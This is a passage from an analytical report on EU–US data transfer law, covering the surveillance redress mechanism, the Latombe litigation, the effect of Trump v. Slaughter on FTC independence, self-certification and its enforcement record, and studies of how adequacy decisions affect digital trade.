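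The privacy group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, objected that bulk surveillance would continue and that European data would still end up in PRISM and UPSTREAM (Fahey, 2025, *The Challenge to EU-US Data flows Before The General Court in Latombe*). This is correct, since the order restricts those programmes without ending them. But it does not settle the legal question, because EU law allows surveillance within limits.

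The United States could not simply open its ordinary courts to Europeans, because the constitution requires people to show that the surveillance affected them. Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026) argue in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that a statute creating a special court would almost certainly have led to litigation over its judges' protection from dismissal. The three scholars had themselves suggested using executive action in 2022, so they are defending a design they helped to promote.

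### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a journalist in Aarhus writes to sources in Yemen through an American email service and suspects that American agencies have unlawfully read her messages. She complains to the Danish data protection authority, in Danish and free of charge. She has to explain what she thinks happened and what remedy she wants, but does not have to prove that any agency holds her data. The Danish authority checks her identity and forwards the complaint, through the EDPB's secretariat, to the Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the US Director of National Intelligence.

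The officer investigates, with access to classified files, and decides whether an agency broke the order or another relevant American law. If one did, the officer can order a remedy, such as deleting the journalist's messages, and the agency must comply. The journalist then receives a standard reply through the Danish authority, stating that the review either found no violation or led to an order for appropriate remediation. She does not learn which happened, or whether anyone read her email.

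She has sixty days to take the case to the Review Court, where three judges examine the file. She cannot see the file or attend, so the judges appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance who argues for her interests but may not tell her what the file contains. The judges can overrule the officer. Whatever they decide, she receives the same either-or reply, and she cannot appeal further. The US Department of Commerce keeps a record of her complaint and must ask the agencies at least every five years whether they have declassified anything about it, so she may eventually learn more.

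The journalist may thus win a remedy without ever finding out. The government has a sound reason for this, since a spy could otherwise file a complaint to learn whether the agencies had noticed him. Some European bodies do the same. France's intelligence oversight commission, for example, tells complainants only that it has made the necessary checks. But the Court of Justice had asked for legal means to see data or have it corrected or erased, and this route can deliver erasure much more easily than access. The EDPB listed the transparency of the process among the points needing continued scrutiny, according to Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic Data Transfers* (2025).

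Because complainants cannot check the outcome themselves, the order relies heavily on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that the Ombudsperson was also supposed to depend on. As Clifford Chance explains, the Board monitors how the agencies carry out the order and reviews whether the officer and the Review Court handle complaints promptly. The Attorney General must also consult the Board before appointing the Review Court's judges.

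The Commission reviewed the framework in 2024 and concluded that the American authorities had put its essential elements in place, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework*.

### Latombe v Commission

In September 2023, Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court to annul the decision (Case T-553/23). He also sits on the board of the French data protection authority, but he sued as a private person whose data online platforms send to the United States. The General Court refused to suspend the decision in the meantime, and on 3 September 2025 it dismissed his whole case.

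An individual who asks the General Court to annul an EU act normally has to show that the act affects him directly. The judges ruled on the substance without deciding whether the applicant had shown this.

Latombe's main plea was that the Review Court is not "an independent and impartial tribunal previously established by law", as Article 47 of the Charter requires. He pointed out that it reviews an intelligence official's decisions and that the Attorney General appoints its judges after consulting an Oversight Board inside the executive. The General Court answered that the official's independence does not matter, because the Review Court exists to correct that official's decisions. It accepted the Oversight Board as an independent agency despite its place in the executive. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, it also noted that only the Attorney General can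 dismiss the Review Court's judges, and only on a valid ground.

The other half of this plea concerned the words "established by law". An American official created the Review Court by regulation, without a vote in Congress. The judges replied that the form of the legal text matters less than whether it secures independence, since essential equivalence does not require identical institutions. That answer is reasonable if the phrase is meant only to protect independence, but under European human rights case law, it is also meant to keep the organisation of the courts out of the executive's discretion. An executive that can create a tribunal by regulation can also abolish it that way, and the judgment does not really deal with that problem.

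Pingen and Wahl (2025) report in *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* that critics also contrasted the General Court's decision with the Court of Justice's strict rulings on judicial independence in Poland. Here the EU seems to ask less of the United States than of a member state, whereas the usual complaint is that it holds foreign countries to a stricter standard than its own members.

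Latombe's second plea was that American agencies can collect European data in bulk without prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The General Court held that *Schrems II* requires only judicial review afterwards, which the Review Court provides. It also considered *Big Brother Watch*, a 2021 ruling in which the European Court of Human Rights listed safeguards for mass interception, including independent authorisation at the outset. The General Court reasoned that safeguards matter less when agencies gather the data than when they later search and use it, and it treated prior authorisation as one safeguard among several.

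That reasoning is open to challenge. Although the intrusion does grow as analysts start to read what they have collected, the human rights court wanted independent authorisation at the point when an agency defines the scope of an operation. A review years later cannot replace a refusal at the start.

The remaining pleas concerned companies. Latombe argued that American law has no general rule against fully automated decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. The judges answered that the GDPR still applies in many such cases and that American statutes cover the most important ones, including credit, employment and insurance. Nash notes that they admitted a gap between American law and the GDPR but thought it too small to matter. Latombe also claimed that the framework's security duties were too weak because they did not cover every use of data. According to Chambers' *EU General Court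 upholds the EU-US Data Privacy Framework*, the judges found that its wording covered all forms of processing.

Fahey calls the judgment "light-touch" and doubts that it will age well. The General Court seems to have trusted the Commission more than the Court of Justice did in either Schrems case. Latombe's case was also fairly narrow. In noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers* (2025), published on the day of the judgment, Schrems predicted that a broader challenge would have a different result.

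### The facts of July 2023

The General Court confirmed only that the United States had ensured adequate protection "on the date of adoption", according to its press release, reprinted by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC, *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework*, 2025). That date was 10 July 2023, so the judges did not consider what had happened in Washington since Trump returned to office in January 2025. They said the Commission could suspend, amend or repeal its decision if American law had changed.

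Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, objects that the Court of Justice has judged earlier adequacy decisions on later facts too. The Court did say in Schrems I that later facts count, but there a national court had asked whether the decision was still valid, whereas Latombe asked for the annulment of the decision as adopted. Nash gives this explanation, and it seems the better one. Judging annulment cases on the facts at adoption is still awkward. A person who sues immediately gets a ruling on facts that are out of date by the time it arrives, and someone who wants a court to consider current facts has to start with a complaint to a national authority, a route that took years in both Schrems cases.

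Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 (Case C-703/25 P). The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds:

- The General Court misjudged the rules for appointing and dismissing the Review Court's judges.
- It was wrong to treat a tribunal that an executive act had created as one established by law.
- It misread Schrems II, the Court of Justice's other surveillance rulings and *Big Brother Watch* when it held that bulk collection needs no prior authorisation.
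- It contradicted itself, and erred in law, when it accepted the president's power to update the purposes of bulk collection in secret.

None of these grounds concerns events after July 2023. The Court of Justice could also dismiss the case without considering the grounds if it decides that Latombe had no right to sue. Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* on 19 November 2026 that Latombe was still waiting for a ruling.

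### What changed in Washington

Trump removed the Oversight Board's three Democratic members in January 2025. That left the board without a quorum, so it probably cannot open new investigations. Two of them sued, and a federal district court ordered their reinstatement in May 2025, holding that a board meant to oversee the executive could not do its job if the president could remove members at will. An appeals court suspended that order on 1 July while it considered the government's appeal.

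The Oversight Board's staff kept working, and in September 2025 they published the PCLOB's *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards for U.S. Signals Intelligence* (2025), the review of the agencies' new rules that the order had called for. It was a staff report with a statement by Beth Williams, the only remaining member. That is better than no review, but the order had relied on a board with members from both parties, and a single member from the president's own party is a weak substitute. The loss of the other members also affects the Review Court, because it is unclear how the Attorney General can meaningfully consult a nearly empty board about new judges.

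The General Court cited the Oversight Board's supervision in its answer on bulk collection, but the Board had been without a quorum for about seven months when the court gave judgment.

In April 2024, after the Commission's decision, Congress renewed Section 702 for two years. It also widened the range of companies that agencies can order to help, to include many businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Congress did not write the order's limits into the statute, much as it had left out Obama's limits in 2018. The limits on foreigners' data therefore still depended on the president when Section 702 came up for renewal again in April 2026.

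The largest change came on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The law allowed the president to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter without giving any of these reasons. Six justices held that this protection was unconstitutional because the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" and the president must therefore control it. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 judgment that had upheld the same protection.

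### Two readings of Slaughter

Schrems's group, noyb, responded the same day in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). It said that the Commission's decision refers to the FTC 259 times and that the Charter requires an independent authority to supervise data protection. The group called on the Commission to withdraw the decision in an orderly way. Schrems announced a new court challenge in July (Rath, *Datentransfers in die USA*, 2026) but had not filed it by mid-November.

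The national authorities were more cautious. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, a letter of 31 July to the justice commissioner, EDPB chair Talus (2026) wrote that an independent supervisory authority is one of the key elements of adequacy, and noted that the Commission's decision expressly relies on the rule that the president can remove FTC commissioners only for cause. She asked the Commission to assess closely whether the judgment affected the framework, but did not ask for a suspension. In *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, the American lawyers Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) warned clients that European courts might now be more likely to overturn the adequacy decision.

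Duball reports that officials on both sides defended the framework at a privacy conference in November 2026. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Commerce Department, saw no practical impact because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. He added that few complaints reach the FTC, since companies, independent dispute bodies and arbitrators deal with them first. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission broadly agreed, though she said the matter was under "ongoing assessment". She stressed that the judgment mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data.

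Greenstein's answer shows that the FTC still has its powers, but Talus had asked about its independence. An authority can be able to act and still hesitate to investigate a company that the president favours. Klingvall's distinction is accurate, and both Schrems judgments were decided on government access to data, but this is limited reassurance because Article 45 of the GDPR requires an independent supervisory authority as well as limits on surveillance. In 2023 the Commission described a legal protection that no longer exists, and it has not yet explained why its conclusion still holds without that protection.

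noyb also goes further than the ruling supports when it declares that the whole structure has collapsed. Christakis and colleagues argue that *Slaughter* leaves the Review Court alone, for several reasons. The justices limited what Congress may impose on a president, and the Review Court's protections come from the executive itself. They expressly left open the position of judges outside the ordinary federal courts. They also kept older case law that allows protection for lower-ranking officials, a category that probably includes judges whom the Attorney General appoints.

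If this is right, an invalidation on commercial grounds would do less damage than the two earlier ones. Companies could move to standard contractual clauses, which never depended on the FTC, and could still cite the order's safeguards in their transfer impact assessments. Europeans would keep their access to the Review Court, because it depends on a separate designation by the Attorney General. The most exposed companies would be those that had joined the framework without also having standard contractual clauses in place.

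The commercial side would be hard to fix permanently. Congress cannot restore the commissioners' protection from removal by statute, because the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution forbids it. The EU cannot easily drop its requirement for independent oversight, because it is in the Charter. The Commission would have to argue that something else, perhaps the courts or the independent dispute bodies, makes up for a regulator under presidential control.

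### A finding that depends on one signature

The legal case for the Review Court rests on the American legal rule that the executive must obey its own regulations while they are in force. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a regulation that gave the Watergate special prosecutor authority to act independently. The president could not ignore the regulation, though the government could have withdrawn it.

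The president accepted these limits voluntarily, which protects the Review Court from *Slaughter* but also allows a president to remove the limits and abolish the court. Christakis and colleagues reply that the government can repeal the regulation only through the public, reasoned procedure needed to adopt it. That may be a low barrier, because the Attorney General adopted the regulation on the day Biden signed the order, without first inviting public comment. The order itself has no such protection, although Trump left it in place when he revoked dozens of Biden's other orders on his first day back in office.

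Self-interest probably explains why. Revoking the order would endanger a decision that thousands of American companies use, so Nash thinks revocation is unlikely. But European companies need the transfers too, so a president could threaten revocation to win concessions in a trade dispute.

Open revocation of the order would be easy to notice. The Oversight Board's decline is harder to assess, because the order's text stayed the same while the body meant to check compliance lost its quorum. The Commission then has to decide how much weakening is too much. It made its adequacy decision conditional on the American rules staying in place, but the decision does not lapse automatically if they are withdrawn. A stricter design would end a finding automatically if the foreign government revoked the instrument behind it or left a named oversight body without a quorum for six months, unless the recognising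 authority publicly renewed the finding.

Legislation would be more durable, though a court could still strike it down. Congress protected FTC commissioners from removal without cause in 1914, and the Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935, but a single judgment ended it in 2026. The same judgment would complicate any AI equivalence test that required an independent regulator, because a federal AI agency built like the FTC could no longer meet that requirement.

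Executive orders can be revoked quickly, as has already happened in American AI policy. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months later. A foreign government that had recognised American oversight based on that order would have lost the basis for its finding.

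## 2000 to 2026: companies certifying themselves

All three EU–US arrangements have relied on self-certification, in which companies that receive European data publicly promise to follow a set of privacy principles. Executive orders govern what American agencies may do with that data, but they do not bind the companies. In November 2026 the Data Privacy Framework had more than 3,700 participants, according to Commerce Department figures that Duball quotes.

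### How a company joins

Suppose a firm in Denver sells appointment software to European dentists and wants to keep their patients' details on its own servers. Nobody obliges it to join the framework. If it decides to, it follows the procedure in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795* (2023) and its annexes:

1. The firm brings its practices into line with the principles, for instance by letting patients see and correct their data.
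2. It drafts a privacy policy with thirteen required elements, including a statement that it follows the principles and a warning that it may have to give data to public authorities.
3. It chooses a body to hear complaints free of charge, either a private dispute service or the EU's national data protection authorities. Companies that receive European staff records must choose the authorities for that data.
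4. It decides whether to verify its own compliance or hire an outside reviewer.
5. It sends the draft policy to the Commerce Department with an application describing the data it will receive and what it will do with it.
6. Once the department is satisfied, the firm publishes the policy and the department adds the firm to a public list. The dentists can send data from that day.
7. The firm renews its certification every year.

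The department's staff read the policy, confirm that the company has registered with its dispute body and paid its fees, and ask the FTC about jurisdiction if they have doubts. They had rejected 33 applications by July 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), which reviews the framework's first year. More often they help a company correct a faulty application. Nobody inspects the Denver firm's servers, so it could leave patients' records without a password and still get onto the list.

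If a firm lets its certification lapse, the department moves it to a public list of inactive firms and gives the reason. The firm must then return or delete the European data, protect it in another approved way such as standard contractual clauses, or keep applying the principles and confirm this every year. If the department removes a firm for persistently breaking the principles, the firm must return or delete the data.

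The earlier schemes worked much the same way. Under Safe Harbor, a company declared to the Commerce Department each year that it complied with seven principles (Hunton Privacy Blog, 2009). Privacy Shield applicants had to find a body to resolve disputes before they certified (US Department of Commerce, *How to Join Privacy Shield*).

### Why breaking the promise is illegal

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce but does not mention privacy. If the Denver firm falsely states in public that it follows the principles, it deceives the dentists and patients who may rely on that statement, so the FTC can act without a general privacy law. The FTC applies the same reasoning to promises unrelated to Europe. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* describes a recent case over misleading promises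 about sharing data with outsiders, in which the outsider was an AI company. In principle, the FTC could also treat an AI developer's breach of its own published safety framework as deception.

A first offence usually ends in a settlement, with the company agreeing to an order to stop the practice, keep records and report to the FTC. If it breaks the order, the company faces large penalties, which in 2023 were up to $50,120 per violation, or per day for a continuing violation. Lying to the Commerce Department in an application can also be an offence under a separate law on false statements.

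Some sectors fall outside Section 5. The FTC Act excludes banks, federal credit unions and the ordinary services of telephone companies. A Spanish bank that sends customer records to an American bank therefore needs standard contractual clauses or another transfer tool. Most charities are also excluded because the Act covers organisations run for profit, and the states regulate most of the insurance business. The Department of Transportation supervises airlines' privacy practices and shares responsibility for ticket agents with the FTC, but by mid-2024 only a few ticket agents and no airlines had joined the framework.

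### What each version changed

| | Safe Harbor (2000) | Privacy Shield (2016) | Data Privacy Framework (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Seven | Seven on the same subjects, with firmer duties | Privacy Shield's principles, updated for the GDPR |
| Checks before listing | Companies joined on their own declaration | Commerce checked the policy and the company's registration with a dispute body | Similar checks; newcomers may not advertise membership until Commerce approves them |
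| Removal from the list | Lapsed members could stay on the list, marked as not current | Commerce removed lapsed members and gave the reason | Unchanged in substance |
| Arbitration | No common panel | A binding panel as a last resort | The same model with updated rules |
| Onward transfer | Notice and an opt-out for most third parties; comparable duties for agents | A contract guaranteeing the same protection | Unchanged in substance |

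Most of the improvements came with Privacy Shield. Arbitration is probably the least useful of them to an ordinary person. Before a patient in Porto can use it against the Denver firm, she must complain to the firm, then to its dispute body, and then through the Portuguese data protection authority to the Commerce Department. The arbitrators sit in the United States, though she can take part by video. They can order the firm to show her the data, correct it or delete it, but they cannot award damages, and she has to pay for any lawyer she brings. She cannot use arbitration if the firm has chosen the European authorities as its dispute body.

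### The Galexia audit

The Commission reviewed Safe Harbor in 2002 and 2004. Both reviews raised serious concerns about whether it protected privacy effectively, according to *The US Safe Harbor* (2008) by Galexia, an Australian consultancy. Galexia then audited the whole membership list.

On 17 October 2008 Galexia downloaded all 1,597 entries. Its researchers checked whether each certification was current, tracked down the privacy policies, and searched them for any mention of Safe Harbor or Europe. They then looked for words such as "dispute" and "complaint" and compared those passages with one of the seven principles, which required an independent way of settling complaints. They did not test the other six. Their main findings were:

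- Only 1,109 organisations were current members. The others had failed to renew or no longer existed, and some entries were duplicates.
- Only 348 met the principle on complaints, a little under a third of the current members. Many of the rest had no public policy, a policy that never mentioned Safe Harbor, or no independent dispute body.
- 206 organisations claimed on their websites to be members when they were not. Private trustmark schemes vouched for the membership of 36 of them.
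- 209 had chosen a dispute service that few consumers could afford. One charged at least $120 an hour for a minimum of four hours, plus a $950 fee, so even the cheapest case cost $1,430.

Galexia's audit assessed companies' policies, so the results did not depend on how carefully companies actually handled data. It also worked from the official list, so it would have missed companies that claimed membership without ever applying. Still, a missing or incomplete policy was a serious failure in this scheme, because the FTC's power depended on what companies had promised. Galexia's figures suggest that most members had not properly made the required promise.

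The Commerce Department could have found this itself, since the audit took only four weeks and used public information. Yet World Privacy Forum's *The US Department of Commerce and International Privacy Activities*, written about ten years into the scheme, reports no evidence that the department had ever audited the scheme. Galexia's *EU/US Safe Harbor* (2013) reports some improvement in compliance and enforcement after the first audit, but non-compliance and false claims were still common.

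### What the FTC's cases were about

The FTC brought 39 actions under Safe Harbor, according to the Benton Institute's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges They Falsely Claimed Participation*. That is few for a scheme that lasted fifteen years and grew to thousands of members. Many of the cases concerned false claims of membership. In October 2009 the FTC announced settlements with six companies that kept claiming membership after their certifications lapsed. Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified* notes that nobody knew what had prompted these investigations, but points to Galexia's list of false claims as a possible cause. Twelve more settlements followed in January 2014, again over claims of current certification. Kelley Drye's *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions* reports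 that the companies ranged from internet providers to National Football League teams.

The pattern continued under Privacy Shield, with around 22 cases. The first three companies had started to certify but never finished. The FTC (2020) reported that, of four companies that settled in January 2020, two had falsely claimed membership and two had let their certifications lapse.

False claims of membership are easy to prove, because an official only has to compare a company's website with the public list. To show that a company misused data, investigators need its internal records. The FTC used subpoenas to look for such misuse among Privacy Shield members. It acted against some companies that had not verified their own compliance, or had not confirmed that they still protected European data after leaving the scheme.

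Three larger cases concerned the way companies handled data, as the FTC explained in a 2023 letter annexed to the European Commission's decision:

- Flo, a fertility-tracking app, had passed users' health information to analytics companies after promising to keep it private.
- CafePress, an online retailer, had failed to secure sensitive data and covered up a major breach.
- Twitter paid $150 million for violating an earlier FTC order, in a case affecting more than 140 million customers.

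In each case, the breach of Privacy Shield was one of several allegations. These cases therefore show that the FTC checks a company's Privacy Shield promises when it is already investigating that company. They are weaker evidence that it would find a breach by a member that had attracted no other attention.

In the same letter, the FTC said it expected to focus its investigations on such substantive breaches and leave most membership problems to the Commerce Department. By October 2024 it had issued no decisions enforcing the new framework, though it was investigating several certified companies. Its leadership has since changed. Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* lists youth privacy, AI and data security as areas where the agency has remained active, and European transfers may be a lower priority.

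### The first year of the current framework

More than 2,800 companies, about 70% of them small or medium-sized, had joined the Data Privacy Framework by July 2024, compared with 2,400 in Privacy Shield's first year. The Commerce Department monitored the framework's members mainly through web searches and media reports, found no breaches of the principles and referred no company for enforcement. The European Commission accepted that the department had been busy setting up the scheme, but asked it to make more use of other tools, such as spot checks and questionnaires.

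The EDPB (2024) was more critical in its own report on the same review. It said American authorities had carried out too few checks on their own initiative, the same complaint it had made about Privacy Shield. The department planned to automate its checks, but the EDPB replied that software could not replace individual investigations.

Few people had complained. Two dispute bodies received 113 complaints between them, of which only eight were eligible. They resolved two of these, two were still pending, and the other four ended because the complainant withdrew or stopped replying. The other dispute bodies reported one more eligible complaint in their annual reports. The European authorities and the Commerce Department had received none about breaches of the principles, and nobody had used arbitration.

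The EDPB also found that inactive companies outnumbered active ones. More than 1,100 had withdrawn, and 2,600 had let their certifications lapse. Many had probably come over from Privacy Shield, since the new framework was only a year old. The framework's website showed that a company had left, but not whether it had returned, deleted or kept its European data. It was also unclear whether companies with lapsed certifications had answered the department's questions.

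Onward transfers were another weak point. Responses from trade associations suggested that some of their members were passing European data to other countries under arrangements weaker than the principles require. The department had published guidance on such transfers for Privacy Shield but not yet for the new framework.

The Commerce Department and the EDPB also disagreed about staff records. The Department applied the special rules for these records only when data moved within a corporate group. The EDPB thought the rules should apply to all employee data, including payroll files that a European employer sends to an outside contractor. Under the Department's interpretation, employees may have no right to complain about that contractor to their own national authority.

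### How much a certification proves

A certification proves that a company has made a public promise, named a body to hear complaints and accepted a regulator's jurisdiction, but it provides little evidence of what the company does with the data.

Officials defend the framework by noting that other bodies handle complaints before the FTC does, but those bodies received few complaints too. Companies may be behaving well, but it is at least as likely that people do not know whom to complain about. The patient in Porto has probably never heard of the Denver firm, and to complain she would have to notice a misuse of her data, trace it to the firm and find the right dispute body. The European Commission concluded that people may not know their rights. The number of complaints is therefore poor evidence of whether companies comply.

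A better defence is that the promise creates a duty where American law might otherwise impose none. Congress has not passed a general privacy law, although twenty states had passed their own by July 2024. An FTC order protects a company's customers worldwide, including those who never complained. Self-certification is also fairly easy for small companies, which may explain why so many have joined.

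This argument is convincing if the alternative is no protection. But European exporters can also use standard contractual clauses, which the patient could enforce herself. Compared with the clauses, self-certification is more convenient for companies and gives an American regulator a clear reason to act, but it leaves the patient with weaker rights of her own.

The lack of checks could also become a legal problem. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that self-certification is acceptable only if someone effectively detects and punishes violations, but it has never ruled on whether the checks on companies were good enough. A future challenger could cite the EDPB's findings and the FTC's loss of independence.

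The Commerce Department could answer much of this criticism with fairly little effort. It can already demand a summary or copy of the privacy terms under which a member passes data to its contractors. If it asked 100 randomly chosen members for these terms, it could estimate the share of members with adequate contracts to within about ten percentage points.

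## What adequacy has done to trade and foreign law

Thousands of American companies have paid fees and rewritten their privacy policies to receive European data, so they presumably value the access. The value of an adequacy decision to a whole economy is harder to estimate, but it matters to governments, because few would change their laws to satisfy the Commission unless they expected to gain from it.

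### The effect on digital trade

Most of the evidence comes from one group of trade economists. Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2026), in *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club*, estimate that an adequacy decision raises digital trade between the EU and the recipient country by 7–9% compared with their non-digital trade.

Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2025, manuscript) measured this using OECD trade figures for 1995 to 2020 and a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries trade from the size of their economies and the obstacles between them. They counted publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications, IT services, computers and electronics as digital.

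The study makes two comparisons. The first covers only digital trade and compares its growth between the EU and adequate countries with its growth between countries without a decision. The second includes all other industries and compares the growth of digital trade between two countries with the growth of the rest of their trade. The second is more convincing because it removes the effect of anything that affected all trade between the two countries in a given year, such as a recession or better political relations.

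| What the economists compared | Countries other than the US | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Digital trade with the EU, against countries without a decision | No detectable change | Up about 8% |
| Digital trade with the EU, against non-digital trade | Up about 9% | Up about 8%, on weaker statistical evidence |
| Digital trade between two adequate countries, against non-digital trade | No detectable change | Up about 9% when one of the two is the US |

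The results depend a good deal on which industries count as digital. When the economists added finance, education, health care, pharmaceuticals and business services, the second comparison no longer showed any effect on trade with the EU. They take this as a sign that adequacy matters most to the industries that depend most on data. But banks and drug companies also handle a lot of personal data, so one would expect adequacy to help them too.

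The last row of the table shows what economists call a club effect. Adequate countries may trade more with each other because European data can move more easily among them, but this effect appeared only in trade with the United States. *Unlocking EU Global Digital Trade* (2023), from the American technology think tank ITIF, concludes that adequacy decisions affect the EU's digital trade only if data can flow to the United States. That goes too far, because the later estimates also found an effect on the EU's trade with other adequate countries. *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the research, gave a wider range of 6–14%.

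Averages also hide large differences between countries. The 2025 manuscript compares Argentina, Israel and New Zealand with artificial counterparts built from similar countries that had no adequacy decision. Israel's digital trade grew strongly after its 2011 decision, while New Zealand's rose only slightly. Argentina's total hardly changed, but it traded less with the United States and more with other countries that had adequacy decisions. Adequacy may therefore redirect trade without increasing it much.

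*International Regulatory Cooperation and Services Trade* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found larger gains. It estimates that adequacy raised exports of digitally deliverable services to other adequate countries by around 28% for Argentina and 11% for Uruguay, though the full effect could take five years or more to develop. These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that the club effect depends on the United States, but the two studies cover different kinds of trade.

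### Did the EU choose countries that were about to trade more?

The Commission considers trade and data flows when choosing partners, so it may have picked countries whose digital trade with Europe would have grown anyway.

Ferracane and colleagues reply that the Commission's justice department handles adequacy, not its trade department, and that many countries with GDPR-style laws have never received a decision. Neither reply does much to answer the objection, because the justice department follows the same published criteria, and the lack of decisions for those countries only confirms that the Commission is selective.

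Their statistical checks are a better answer. The model controls for permanent differences between countries and for any steady growth in trade between a particular pair. In the five years before a decision, future recipients' digital trade with the EU did not differ detectably from that of countries that never received one. A clear gap appeared by the second year after the decision.

These checks cannot rule out a sudden change that affected only one pair of trading partners. Suppose European banks had begun buying large quantities of Israeli security software around 2010, and this had helped persuade the Commission to finish its adequacy assessment of Israel. That growth would appear in the model as an effect of the decision.

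Another result in the manuscript suggests that this is a real problem. Trade agreements with binding data protection clauses were associated with nearly 40% more digital trade, about four times the estimate for adequacy. The clauses alone are unlikely to explain so large a difference. More likely, governments negotiate them with partners whose digital trade is already growing fast, and the same could be true of adequacy.

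The 7–9% estimate also relies on few cases. The EU issued fourteen decisions between 2000 and 2020, but the trade data omit Uruguay and five small territories. That leaves eight decisions covering seven countries, and Japan's came only a year before the data end. The estimate is plausible, but probably closer to an upper limit than a midpoint.

### What losing adequacy would cost

The New Economics Foundation's *The cost of data inadequacy* (2020) includes only companies' compliance costs in its estimate of the United Kingdom's losses. The think tank also expected trade and investment to fall but did not model this, and it described the overall prospect as "far from economic armageddon".

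The British government later put the cost of compliance at less than half the think tank's figure and added an estimate for trade. In its impact assessment for the *Data (Use and Access) Act*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) estimated that losing adequacy would mean a one-time cost of £190 million to £460 million for new contracts and £210 million to £420 million a year in lost exports. It did not estimate how likely the loss of adequacy was. In its *Written Evidence (DAT0013)* to the House of Lords, the department valued continued adequacy at about £2 billion over ten years.

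The government's trade figure is much smaller than the economists' estimates imply. The department put data-enabled trade between the UK and the EU at £161 billion in 2022. If losing adequacy undid a gain of 7–9% on all of this trade, it would fall by £10 billion to £13 billion a year. The comparison is crude because the £161 billion includes imports and covers more industries than the economists' definition, but the gap is too wide for definitions alone to explain. The government counted mainly the direct effect of contract costs on exports, which could miss customers who choose a supplier inside the EU instead. The economists may have credited adequacy with growth that had other causes.

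The United States has lost adequacy twice, which should offer better evidence than a forecast. Ferracane and colleagues mention that digital exports fell after Safe Harbor ended in 2015 and recovered the next year, when Privacy Shield began. Their data stop in 2020, before the three-year gap that followed Schrems II. The obvious next step would be to study that gap, though the pandemic would complicate the analysis.

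The loss remains hypothetical for Britain. The EU's renewed adequacy decisions for the country run until 27 December 2031, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU renews post-Brexit data decision* (2025).

### Laws that governments changed to win a decision

The strongest evidence that adequacy has changed a country's law is a rule that would serve no purpose without it. Japan's Supplementary Rules are the best example, since they protect only data from the EU. Japan's independent regulator is weaker evidence because it predates the adequacy talks. Japan may have put other commitments at risk to get its decision. Vink (2023), in *EU Data Adequacy and Digital Trade*, argues that Japan's limits on passing European data to other countries conflict with earlier trade agreements, under which a partner could sue.

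South Korea offers stronger evidence that adequacy can influence foreign law. Its adequacy talks with the EU stalled because its data protection commission lacked independence and enforcement powers. In early 2020 the National Assembly made the commission a separate agency and gave it powers that other government bodies had held. The European Commission concluded the talks in March 2021. Korean companies had also complained about overlapping regulators, so adequacy was not the only reason for the reform, but it probably affected its timing and design.

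Argentina and Uruguay also reformed their laws to obtain adequacy, according to Ferracane and colleagues, and their experience helped other countries in the region develop data protection standards. IAPP's *Uruguay hands out adequacy decisions* reports that Uruguay's regulator now cites the Commission's findings in its own decisions, as it did when it recognised South Korea and the companies in the EU–US framework.

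The prospect of losing adequacy can also restrain a government. When the United Kingdom rewrote its data law, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the proposals were aligned with the EU's criteria so that the UK could keep its adequacy status. The restraint was only partial, given the changes that Lynskey and colleagues criticise.

Brazil is harder to classify. It passed a general data protection law in 2018, more than seven years before its adequacy decision, and made its regulator formally autonomous in 2022. The law closely resembles the GDPR, but a legislature can copy a well-known model without expecting an adequacy decision in return.

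Most countries outside the EEA with data privacy laws have no adequacy decision. *Privacy and/or Trade* (2023) cites a count of 145 countries with such laws in 2021. About 115 of them were outside the EEA, and at the start of that year only twelve countries and territories had an adequacy decision. Mexico, for example, has a data protection law and has joined Convention 108 but has no decision.

Copying the EU's rules without getting adequacy may even reduce a country's trade. *The Brussels effect in Africa*, a study of 54 countries, found that strict domestic data rules and conditions on transfers abroad were both associated with less digital services trade within Africa, although the results varied with income. No African country has an adequacy decision, so those with such rules bear the burden without getting easier access to European data.

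Other powers can compete with the EU's offer. According to CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, Argentina pledged in a trade framework with the United States to treat the US as adequate under Argentine law. If Argentina lets European data go on to any American company, rather than only those in the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, the Commission will have to ask whether Argentina itself still provides adequate protection.

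### What the GDPR changed without adequacy

Adequacy gets some credit that belongs to the GDPR itself, which binds foreign companies that sell to people in the EU whether or not the companies' home country has an adequacy decision.

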